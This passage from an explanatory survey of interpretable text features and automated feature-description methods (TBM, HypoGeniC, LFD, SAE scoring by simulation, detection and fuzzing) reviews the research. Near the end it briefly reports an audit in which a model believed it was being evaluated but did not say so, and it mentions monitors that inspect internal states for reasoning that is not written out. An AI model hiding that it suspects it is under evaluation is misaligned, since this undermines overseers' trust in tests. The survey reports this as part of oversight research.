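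GPT-4 also measured the fake news concepts poorly. The median correlation between its scores and those of crowd workers was 0.81 on restaurant reviews, but only 0.32 on fake news. GPT-4 answered the question for one of the fake news concepts, "fact checking", without being able to look anything up.

Readable concepts can expose a flaw in a dataset. One of the 12 tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, which should require reading both. Some of TBM's concepts concern only one of the two sentences but still help predict the answer. Other researchers had already shown that this dataset contains such shortcuts.

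Three of the researchers also judged the concepts from six datasets. They found that 25 percent repeated an earlier concept and 15 percent amounted to performing the prediction task directly.

The datasets are small because GPT-4 has to answer a separate question for every concept and text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) and *ClinStructor* (2025) both criticise TBM for needing so many questions. The first trains individual neurons to detect the concepts, and the second extracts all its features in one step instead of over many rounds. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues) uses a small language model to build the concepts. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) is designed for cases with only a few labelled texts, and predicts directly from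 the similarity between a text and each concept. However, researchers still commonly use a large language model to propose concepts, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes in its review of the field.

### HypoGeniC

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HypoGeniC, a method that proposes complete hypotheses about the target variable instead of concepts, for example that tweets with a direct request such as "RT this" are more likely to be retweeted. A language model writes the first hypotheses from a few labelled examples. It then works through the training texts, using each of the most promising hypotheses to make a prediction for each text. The method sets aside texts for which too many of these predictions are wrong. Whenever it has set aside enough texts, the language model writes new hypotheses from them, and the method keeps the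 best of the old and new hypotheses.

Each hypothesis has a reward that determines whether it is used next:

reward = (correct predictions / n) + α√(log t / n)

Here n is the number of texts on which the method has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of training texts so far, and α sets the size of a bonus for hypotheses with few trials. With α = 0.5 and t = 100, a hypothesis that was right on 33 of 50 texts has a reward of 0.66 + 0.15 = 0.81. One that was right on 3 of 5 has a reward of 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08, so it gets another trial even though its accuracy is lower. The bonus keeps the method from dropping a good hypothesis after a few unlucky texts.

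HypoGeniC has no strict bottleneck, because its language model is given the text along with the hypotheses, and parts of the text that the hypotheses don't cover can influence its answer. In TBM, a linear model receives only the concept scores. Zhou and colleagues did find that hypotheses written by one language model also helped another to predict, which is evidence that the hypotheses themselves are informative.

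With 200 training examples per task, HypoGeniC was on average 13.9 percent more accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews than the same language models shown three examples. One of its hypotheses was that reviews mentioning a special occasion, such as a birthday, are more likely to be truthful. On pairs of Upworthy headlines, the improvement was only 3.3 percent and was not significant at the 5 percent level for any of the three language models.

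Zhou and colleagues also report that accuracy on headlines would reach 84.1 percent if the model could choose the best hypothesis for each pair with hindsight. This is weak evidence of the hypotheses' quality, because at least one of three coin flips would pick the right headline from a pair 87.5 percent of the time.

### NLParam

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents NLParam, a method that falls between an SAE and TBM because it finds each feature as a direction in the embedding space before putting it into words. A numerical weight can be changed from 0.50 to 0.51, but a description such as "discusses sports" can't be adjusted by such a small amount. NLParam therefore replaces each description with a list of numbers, adjusts those numbers until they fit the data, and then converts the result back into words.

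To put a fitted direction into words, NLParam sorts a sample of texts by how strongly their embeddings point in that direction. A language model reads the sorted texts and suggests what those near the end of the list have in common. NLParam then has a language model mark which texts fit each suggestion and keeps the suggestions whose marks correlate best with the direction. It repeatedly finds the description that contributes least, fits a new direction in its place while holding the other descriptions fixed, and puts that direction into words. HypotheSAEs has no such loop because its SAE features don't depend on their descriptions.

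Besides predicting a target variable, the same procedure can sort texts into groups or track topics over time. Zhong and colleagues tested it on datasets where they knew the right descriptions. On Wikipedia articles, it recovered the category of athletes as "sports", with an F1 score of 0.98. For artists, the closest description was "music", which had an F1 of only 0.37 because it covered many other articles and missed artists who are not musicians. The closest description for both plants and animals was "a specific species of plant or animal".

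### Dataset featurization

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) chooses features without a target variable. It scores a list of features by how much the list helps a language model predict the words of the texts. For example, a model told that a text "reviews a novel" will assign a higher probability to the word "chapter". The paper measures prediction with perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

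The method has GPT-4o compare each text with five others chosen at random and propose five features that set it apart. It groups proposals with similar embeddings, keeps one from each group, and discards any feature present in fewer than 5 percent of texts. It then builds the final list one feature at a time. At each step it tries every remaining candidate and adds the one that most lowers the average perplexity of the texts, given the features each text has.

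Bravansky and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles and Amazon reviews. For each source, they mixed 100 texts from each of five known categories and checked how well the features reflected those categories, which the method was not given. The method did better than asking GPT-4o directly for 50 topic features, and it reached 95 percent of its best performance with half as many features as direct prompting needed. Part of the advantage may come from using more data, because the direct prompt had room for only 100 of the 500 texts. The proposed features beat direct prompting only after the final selection by perplexity. In a separate test, the method's features predicted people's preferences between chatbot answers as well as features written by experts did.

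*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* is a simpler method that doesn't use a target variable. It groups features that a language model identified in 100,000 chat transcripts. It needs only one language model call per piece of transcript, but it doesn't check whether a feature's name fits the other texts. It is unrelated to the similarly named method of Wang and colleagues, described next.

| Method | What the language model sees when it proposes features | Which features stay |
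|---|---|---|
| TBM | Texts that the current model gets wrong | Those that improve predictions |
| HypoGeniC | Labelled examples, then texts that several hypotheses get wrong | Those with high accuracy or few trials so far |
| NLParam | Texts sorted by a fitted direction | Those that most improve the statistical model's fit |
| Dataset featurization | One text beside five random ones | Those that most help to predict the texts' words |

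### LLM-assisted Feature Discovery

None of these four methods checks whether a second reader would apply a description in the same way. In TBM, the same model writes a concept and measures it, so a vague concept can still predict well if the model consistently applies an interpretation that other readers might not share. Wang and colleagues designed LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD; LLM stands for large language model) to prevent this. LFD uses three models from different companies. Grok-4-fast proposes features, GPT-4o-mini marks the texts, and DeepSeek independently marks them again.

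LFD begins by showing the proposing model two random groups of texts, one from each class of the target variable, and asking what distinguishes them. The first one to three features LFD accepts usually capture the most obvious differences. Once comparing random groups stops producing improvements, LFD switches to matched pairs of similar texts with opposite labels.

Suppose the task is to recognise sports news, and the proposing model compares an article about a football club's latest match with one about a fall in the club's share price. Both articles mention a sports team, so the model has to propose a more specific feature, such as whether the text gives a final score. LFD picks pairs of medium similarity because near-identical texts differ only in trivial details and very different texts differ in too many ways.

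The proposing model writes features in two forms, which Wang and colleagues call lanes. In the lexical lane, it writes a regular expression, a search pattern that a computer can apply to any text. This suits features such as "contains a final game score". In the semantic lane, it writes step-by-step reading instructions for properties that no pattern can capture, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative".

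DeepSeek then marks the texts using only each feature's definition, without seeing GPT-4o-mini's answers. LFD rejects the feature if Cohen's kappa between the two sets of marks is below 0.70. Regular expressions always pass, because a computer gives the same answer every time. But a kappa of 1 doesn't make the description accurate. A pattern for two numbers joined by a hyphen would find "3-1" but also "9-11".

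Features that pass must improve predictions on held-out texts beyond what the earlier features achieve. If LFD already has a feature for final scores, a second feature for "reports the result of a match" may correlate strongly with the label and still add almost nothing. A feature for transfers between clubs could add more, even with a weaker correlation, because it identifies sports articles that contain no score. LFD stops when no candidate adds enough, then removes any feature it can drop without loss.

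### What a kappa of 0.70 guarantees

The formula for kappa shows why a threshold of 0.70 limits each model to about 8 percent wrong marks. Suppose each model gives a wrong answer on a share η of the texts, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

pₒ = (1 − η)² + η²

If half of the texts really have the feature, chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula for kappa simplifies to

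κ = (pₒ − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2η)²

Solving for η gives the limit (1 − √κ)/2, which is 0.082 at a kappa of 0.70. Rarer features need a lower error rate to pass. If only a tenth of the texts have the feature, two models that are each wrong 8.2 percent of the time reach a kappa of just 0.46. Any feature that passes therefore has an error rate of at most about 8 percent.

Wrong marks also make it harder to learn from the features. Wang and colleagues use a standard result to bound how much worse a trained classifier can be than the best classifier of its kind with error-free marks:

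extra error ≤ 1/(1 − 2η) × O(√((d + log(1/δ))/N))

N is the number of training texts, d measures how flexible the classifier is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The O(…) term is the usual bound for clean data, up to a constant, and the first factor is how much wrong marks inflate it. With η = 0.082, the factor is 1/0.837, or about 1.20. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of N, an analyst would need about 1.4 times as many texts to offset this increase.

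As with human coders, these limits assume that the two models make errors equally often and independently. If one model makes more errors than the other, kappa limits only their combined reliability. Independence is also doubtful, because language models learn from much the same text. Wang and colleagues compared agreement between the models with agreement between people and estimated a realistic inflation factor of 1.30 to 1.45. The bound also applies to each feature separately, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of a classifier that combines 20 features.

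### Accuracy and cost

Wang and colleagues compared LFD with TBM and several other methods on ten yes/no tasks, with 1,000 texts each. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive texts and the share of negative texts that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The sparse probe in the table is a regression that selects from the 3,072 uninterpretable numbers in an embedding.

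| Task | LFD | TBM | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising texts | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.585 |
| Loan applications | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| Science and technology news | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.915 |
| Gaslighting | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.620 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.565 | 0.550 | 0.630 |
| Sports news | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| World news | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.915 |
| Business news | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.895 |
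| Sarcasm | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.750 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.870 |
| Mean | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.790 |

LFD and TBM each win five tasks and have almost the same mean. A classifier that uses the full embedding averages 0.782 in balanced accuracy, about 0.07 to 0.08 higher than the readable features. LFD does best where explicit rules capture much of the difference between the classes. On advertising texts and loan applications, it even beats the sparse probe. It does badly on sarcasm and fake reviews, where the classes differ in tone and context. On fake reviews, a regression on individual words, which is also readable, reaches 0.740, compared with 0.600 for LFD.

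Small differences in the table mean little, because the figures come from a single train-test split and Wang and colleagues did not rerun LFD's proposal stage to see how much the results would vary. They also ran TBM with GPT-4o-mini, whereas Ludan and colleagues used GPT-4, so TBM may do better with a stronger model.

LFD costs $5 to $15 and takes three to ten hours per 1,000 texts. TBM costs $1 to $2, and the embedding methods cost a few cents and run in seconds. Wang and colleagues recommend LFD only where people must be able to inspect how a decision was made, as in lending or content moderation. Even there, someone who knows the explicit rules can reword a text to evade them.

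### Label leakage

TBM's best result is 0.980 on sports news, with only two concepts. One of them, "mention of athlete or sports team", scores 0.972 by itself. Its marks have a correlation of 0.94 with the sports label, so the concept nearly duplicates the label, a problem known as label leakage. An analyst who asks what distinguishes sports news from other news learns only that it is about sports. The HypoGeniC feature for diners' disappointment, which Movva and colleagues criticised, has the same fault.

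Choosing features by accuracy alone favours such concepts. When half of the texts are positive and a feature is present in about half of them, its correlation with the label is

ρ = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

For the sports concept this gives 2 × 0.972 − 1 = 0.944, which matches the measured value. Picking the most accurate feature therefore means picking the one closest to the label, and no feature can do better than a perfect restatement of the label. A more informative feature, such as whether an article contains a final score, has a much lower balanced accuracy. If 40 percent of sports articles and 1 percent of others contain one, the feature's balanced accuracy is (0.40 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.70. If the sports concept is already in the model, adding this feature can correct very few of the remaining errors, so a method that keeps only improvements will probably reject it.

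This correlation is the simplest automatic measure of leakage. TBM had at least one concept with a correlation above 0.60 on four of the ten tasks, all of them news topics. On the other six tasks, LFD averages 0.631 and TBM 0.605. LFD's highest correlation on any task was 0.59, for a feature that detects a standard template in loan applications. The second measure is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a feature's description and the embedding of the question that defines the task. LFD's features were less leaky on this measure too, and human raters in the same study, which had 232 participants in total, also judged them less leaky.

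The two measures can disagree about a concept. For sarcasm, TBM proposed "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", which come close to restating the task. No sarcasm concept exceeded the 0.60 threshold, presumably because GPT-4o-mini is not very good at recognising sarcasm, however the concept is worded. A poorly measured restatement can therefore pass a correlation test, but a comparison of meanings is more likely to catch it. A high correlation also does not always mean that a concept restates the task, since a specific and informative property may happen to separate the classes well.

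LFD can reject features above a chosen correlation, but Wang and colleagues switched that rule off to test whether the rest of the design was enough. It was enough on these ten tasks, but the design offers less protection at the start, because the first features come from random groups rather than matched pairs and have no earlier features to duplicate. If the proposing model began with "is about sports", LFD could accept it, and the selection rule would then reject most of the specific features that followed.

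## Describing a learned feature and scoring the description

A learned feature begins as a column of activations, one for each text. To describe it, researchers show a language model, the explainer, some texts with high activations and some with low ones, and ask what distinguishes the two groups. In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues give GPT-4o ten texts of each kind, cut to at most 256 words each. They ask for a concrete description that is as specific as possible while still covering every text in the high group. If all the high texts mention golden or Labrador retrievers, the description should be "mentions retriever dogs", because "mentions dogs" is too general and "mentions Golden retrievers" leaves out some of the texts.

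The explainer's description of a feature varies between runs because each run draws different texts and the explainer's output is partly random. Movva and colleagues therefore collect three candidate descriptions and test each with a second model, the scorer. The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, marks which of 200 texts fit the candidate, 100 with high activations and 100 with low ones. They keep the candidate for which the scorer's marks best match the activations.

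Movva and colleagues compared several versions of this procedure on 100 features of Yelp reviews, measuring the match by F1. Using one candidate instead of three lowered F1 by 0.04, while using five raised it by 0.01. Showing the explainer 10 texts instead of 20 lowered F1 by 0.03, and showing it 50 did not improve the score. Presenting the texts as a single list sorted by activation, as NLParam does, gave an F1 0.06 lower than presenting them in two separate groups. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help, though the researchers expected that models better at reasoning might benefit.

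Scoring accounts for most of the cost. On the congressional speeches, skipping this step and using the first candidate description reduced the cost from $1.29 to $0.15. Of the 20 descriptions, 14 were still significant, compared with 15 when the candidates were scored.

### Which texts the explainer sees

The choice of high texts determines how general the description is. By default, Movva and colleagues draw them from the top tenth of the texts on which the feature is active. On Wikipedia articles, this gave descriptions that were too narrow. In their example, a feature is active on articles about European leaders but most active on those about Napoleon, so an explainer that sees only the top articles will answer "articles about Napoleon". Drawing from the top fifth produced descriptions about as general as Wikipedia's categories. For congressional bills, the researchers used the top half.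 No setting is correct for every study, because a historian of France may want the narrower description.

Features inside a language model need a slightly different procedure because they are active on single tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) show the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. At their prices, describing a million features this way costs about $200. They also ran into the Napoleon problem. Descriptions written from only the strongest passages were concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature. Descriptions written from random passages across the whole active range covered more of it but sometimes fit the strongest passages less well. Taking equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the range could produce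 a description too broad to mean anything.

### Precision, recall and fidelity

A description can be wrong by covering too much or too little. A 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every passage on which the feature is active, but also many on which it is inactive. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only passages on which the feature is active, but misses those with "won't".

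Precision is the share of the texts fitting a description on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the texts activating the feature that fit the description. "The word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision, and "'stop' after 'don't'" has the reverse. Fidelity requires both to be high, and so does a good F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fidelity matters to an analyst because HypotheSAEs selects features by their activations but reports their descriptions. A feature may predict clicks very well while an inaccurate description of it predicts nothing. Movva and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 limits how much predictive power the description can lose. Let S(Z) be the feature's separation score, ignoring its sign, and S(Ẑ) the same score for the description. For a target variable between 0 and 1,

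|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Pr[Z = 0] is the share of texts on which the feature is inactive, and Pr[Ẑ = 0] is the share that do not fit the description. Both are close to 1 for rare features, so δ is roughly the larger of 1 − precision and 1 − recall. The description's separation score is therefore at least S(Z) − δ, which justifies selecting features before describing them.

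Suppose a feature is active on 10 percent of headlines and has a separation score of 0.40. Its description has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.7.

1. The headlines that activate the feature and also fit the description make up 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent of the total.
2. These are 70 percent of all the headlines that fit the description, so 8/0.7 = 11.4 percent fit it and 88.6 percent do not.
3. The limit is δ = (1 − 0.7)/0.886 = 0.34.
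4. The description's separation score is at least 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.06.

A description that looks fairly accurate is thus guaranteed a separation score of only 0.06 out of 0.40. The bound is low because it allows for the worst case, in which every headline that activates the feature wins its test and every headline that the description wrongly includes loses. Real errors are rarely this extreme. If the wrongly included headlines win as often as other headlines without the feature, and the headlines the description misses win as often as others with the feature, the description's separation score is about 0.27.

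For weaker features, the bound often guarantees nothing. Several of the headline descriptions had a separation score of 0.16, and at that score the bound is informative only if precision and recall both exceed about 0.86. In practice, researchers have to apply a description to held-out texts to show that it predicts the target variable.

### Does higher fidelity give better predictions?

Movva and colleagues tested this on the 20 Yelp features that best predicted the star rating. GPT-4o wrote ten candidate descriptions of each feature, and they kept the ones with the highest and lowest F1. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best descriptions and 0.53 for the worst. GPT-4o-mini then marked which of 10,000 held-out reviews matched each of the 40 descriptions. Together, the 20 best descriptions predicted the star rating with an R² of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the 20 worst. For 17 of the 20 features,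 the description with the higher F1 was also the better predictor by itself.

For one feature, the best candidate description was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", with an R² of 0.10. The worst, with an R² of 0.003, described the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint. The same explainer produced both from the same column of activations, so an analyst who accepted the first description could have concluded that the feature had nothing to do with ratings.

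Half of the 200 texts count as positive, so a description that fits every text has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The worst candidates' median F1 of 0.53 is below that. These scores cannot be used directly in the formula in Proposition 3.1, because its precision and recall refer to all texts, whereas the low group here contains only texts that activate the feature weakly. GPT-4o-mini both scored the candidates and marked the held-out reviews, so the experiment may partly favour descriptions that this model can apply easily.

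Even good descriptions can lose information. On Yelp, replacing the activations of the 20 selected features with marks based on their descriptions lowered R² by 0.06, while on the congressional speeches the same step did not lower it. The loss on Yelp could come from inaccurate descriptions, mistakes in marking, or the change from graded activations to yes/no answers.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

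Researchers who describe features inside language models have developed several other automatic scores. The oldest is simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The scorer reads the description and a text and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

If each word is treated as a token, the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 in "We won't stop here" and all 0 in "The bus stop is near". A scorer given the correct description might predict 10 for the first "stop" and 0 for every other word, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1. If the description is just "the word 'stop'", the scorer predicts 10 for both uses of "stop", and the correlation over the nine words falls to 0.66.

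Simulation usually mixes the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random ones. Few random texts contain "stop", so the broad description's score would drop only slightly. Even so, simulation scores were low in the original study. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had a description that scored at least 0.8.

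Detection is a simpler task, in which the scorer sees whole passages and decides which activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 passages from across the active range and 20 random inactive ones, and calculated balanced accuracy. Suppose "stop" follows "don't" in half of the active passages and "won't" in the other half. A scorer with the narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'" would find 25 of the 50 and correctly reject all 20 inactive ones, for a score of (0.50 + 1.00)/2 = 0.75. With "the word 'stop'", it would find all 50, and if one inactive passage happened to contain the word, the score would be (1.00 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975. A description that is too broad can score well because random inactive passages rarely match it. A harder version would use inactive passages that activate features with similar directions.

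In fuzzing, every passage activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the scorer decides which markings are right. It should accept "We won't stop here" with "stop" marked and reject the same sentence with "here" marked. A description that identifies the right words but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. Both methods are also much cheaper than simulation, because the scorer does not have to write a number for every token. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 for detection or fuzzing and $4,700 for simulation.

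Paulo and colleagues add two scores that need no written answers from the scorer:

- **Embedding score.** A small model turns the description and the passages into embeddings. The score is the AUC for telling active passages from inactive ones by their similarity to the description. A description such as "articles about Napoleon" should be closer to a passage about Waterloo than to one about beetles.
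- **Surprisal score.** A language model calculates how much more probable a passage becomes when the description precedes it, compared with a fixed substitute. "Articles about Napoleon" should make the passage about Waterloo more probable and do little for the beetles. The score is again an AUC. Dataset featurization uses the same idea to choose features.

Purity, a measure that Feldhus and Kopf list from work by Puri and colleagues in 2025, is high when a feature's strong activations come almost entirely from the described concept. If three of the ten texts with the highest activations on a "Napoleon" feature are about Bismarck, the description accounts for only seven of them. A feature can have high purity even if some texts about Napoleon don't activate it.

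### Writing new texts to test a feature

A direct way to look for missing activations is to test the feature on new texts. In generation scoring, EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts from a description and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, few or none of the ten texts did. A low score could mean either that the description leaves out a necessary condition, such as the "don't" before "stop", or that the feature is inactive on texts it ought to cover.

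Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove the ambiguity by leaving out the description. They give 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. If seven of ten new passages about watermelons activate a watermelon feature, its sensitivity is 0.7. When they included automatic descriptions in an early trial, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

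Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the internal states of Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The 82 make up only 6 percent, though the researchers had already excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, mostly because those features were rare or needed longer passages to become active. People who compared the failed passages with real ones mostly could not tell them apart.

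A feature can be inactive on a text that fits its description. One known cause is that a more specific feature can take over part of a general one. An SAE allows only a few active features at a time, so it may activate "algebra" on an algebra text and leave "mathematics" inactive. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew larger, which fits this explanation. An engineer who relies on such a feature to detect harmful requests would miss some of them. The problem affects an analyst of headlines less, because marking every headline by the description also picks up those on which the feature was wrongly inactive.

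### Ready-made descriptions

Public collections offer descriptions for many SAEs, so researchers can skip this procedure. But the explainer usually wrote those descriptions from general web text, and the same feature may have a different role in a particular study. Jiang and colleagues had to rewrite their most important descriptions.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a more striking failure. They had Gemma 3 grade 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and recorded its SAE features just before it gave each grade. They then selected the 140 features that were disproportionately active either on summaries that experts had rated well or on those rated badly, and looked them up on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions.

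| Subject of the description | Features |
|---|---|
| Numbers or quantities | 36 |
| Code or markup | 21 |
| Greetings and conversational openings | 6 |
| Other topics with no evident link to judging text | 50 |
| No description available | 27 |

A search for words related to the four criteria matched only 13 percent of the entries, counting a feature once for each criterion it was selected for. Most of those matches were accidental, such as "code structure delimiters", which matched on "structure". Only a few descriptions, such as "errors and mistakes", were actually related to the quality of a summary.

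The features carried information about quality. For coherence, a simple classifier using 74 of them agreed with the experts at 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma 3's grades reached 0.50. The classifier had the advantage of training on expert ratings, but a similar classifier using the probabilities Gemma 3 gave to each grade reached only 0.51.

Haldar and colleagues point out that features for numbers are to be expected when the model is about to write a number. The descriptions may also be accurate for web text. A feature that is active on sums in ordinary documents may help to separate good summaries from bad ones in this task, and a description written from ordinary documents would not reveal that. To learn what a feature picks out in summaries, an analyst has to show summaries to the explainer.

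### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features cannot be explained from example texts, however well chosen. EleutherAI found one that was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it made the model more likely to predict words such as "her", "she" and "herself" next. The explainer could describe the feature only after seeing which words it made more likely.

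Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to find such effects:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each token. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes one matrix multiplication and no search for active texts.
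- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random passages, then again with the feature held at a high activation. The explainer sees the tokens whose scores changed most.

The two kinds of description can complement each other. For example, one feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the idea of war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

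To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each description two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five, by any margin. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature in the model being studied while it continues openings such as "I think". They do the same with two other features chosen at random, and a judge model picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

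Descriptions written from active texts generally did better on the input test, and those written from output tokens did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods worked better than using any one of them in nearly every comparison. Among 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the description from active texts and the one from VocabProj were similar for 41. They covered different but complementary aspects for 23, the VocabProj description was more general for another 23, and the two were unrelated for 13.

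Output tokens can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens and descriptions to write prompts for features that had never been active in a large collection of texts. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the model's main running state, but only 9 percent of those from the layers that update it. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text. Full sentences written from the descriptions worked in only 12 percent of the successful cases, so the descriptions contributed less than the overall activation rates suggest.

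Paulo and colleagues' intervention score rates a description by how well it fits the feature's effects on a model's output. It measures how much more probable the description becomes when a language model is given text written with the feature amplified rather than text written normally. One of their features makes a model write words connected with reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Scores have to be compared at the same strength of amplification, because strong enough amplification makes any model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe.

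These methods suit an engineer who wants to control a model. They do not apply to the SAEs in HypotheSAEs, which work on finished embeddings of headlines or reviews and play no part in predicting a next word.

### Translating internal states directly into text

Newer systems do without separate features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns the model's internal state at a given point into a passage of text, and the other rebuilds the state from that passage alone. As with an SAE, training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt states, but the state is encoded as a written passage instead of a few active features.

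This training does not directly reward passages for being understandable to people or true of the model. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the passages became more informative as training went on, and often revealed facts the model could infer from the conversation, such as a user's occupation. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the passages helped uncover cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings using independent methods.

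A translation of this kind describes one internal state on one text. It doesn't give an analyst a feature to measure across 10,000 headlines and relate to clicks, so it is more useful to engineers than to editors. Engineers can use it for monitoring, for example. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports for Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal states directly.

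## How far automatic scores can be trusted

An automatic score is trustworthy if repeating the scoring gives about the same result and people who judge the same texts reach the same conclusion. How much error is tolerable depends on how the score is used. Researchers comparing two SAEs average the scores of hundreds of features, so random errors partly cancel. An engineer looking for the ten most interpretable features, or an analyst choosing between two descriptions of one feature, has to rely on individual scores, so errors matter more.

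### Changing one part of the procedure at a time

To find out whether scores repeat, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, took SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They scored each feature by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, then repeated the scoring with one change at a time:

- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), from C4 (web pages), from Wikipedia or from computer code on GitHub.
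- **Random draw.** Five times, they picked 10 passages at random from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Wording.** They scored the original description and three paraphrases of it.

Their measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

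ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance between features and σ²(within) the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 between repeated scores of one feature, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the standard deviation between repeated scores is 0.4, the ICC falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. An estimate can be slightly negative when two scores of the same feature are no more alike than the scores of two different features.

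In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

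Rewording a description changed simulation and detection scores little but fuzzing scores a great deal. This is a bad sign for fuzzing, because a paraphrase should pick out the same tokens as the original. A new random draw changed scores much more than rewording did. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five draws, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Checking that descriptions stay the same therefore cannot replace repeating the scoring.

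A low ICC across corpora may reflect a real difference, since a feature can play a different role in code than in encyclopedia articles. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Similar scores across corpora can also come from very different descriptions. For one Apertus feature, the explainer described headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. All four descriptions had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. They can't all be right about the feature as a whole, so each score applies only to texts like those used to compute it.

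### What the random draw changes

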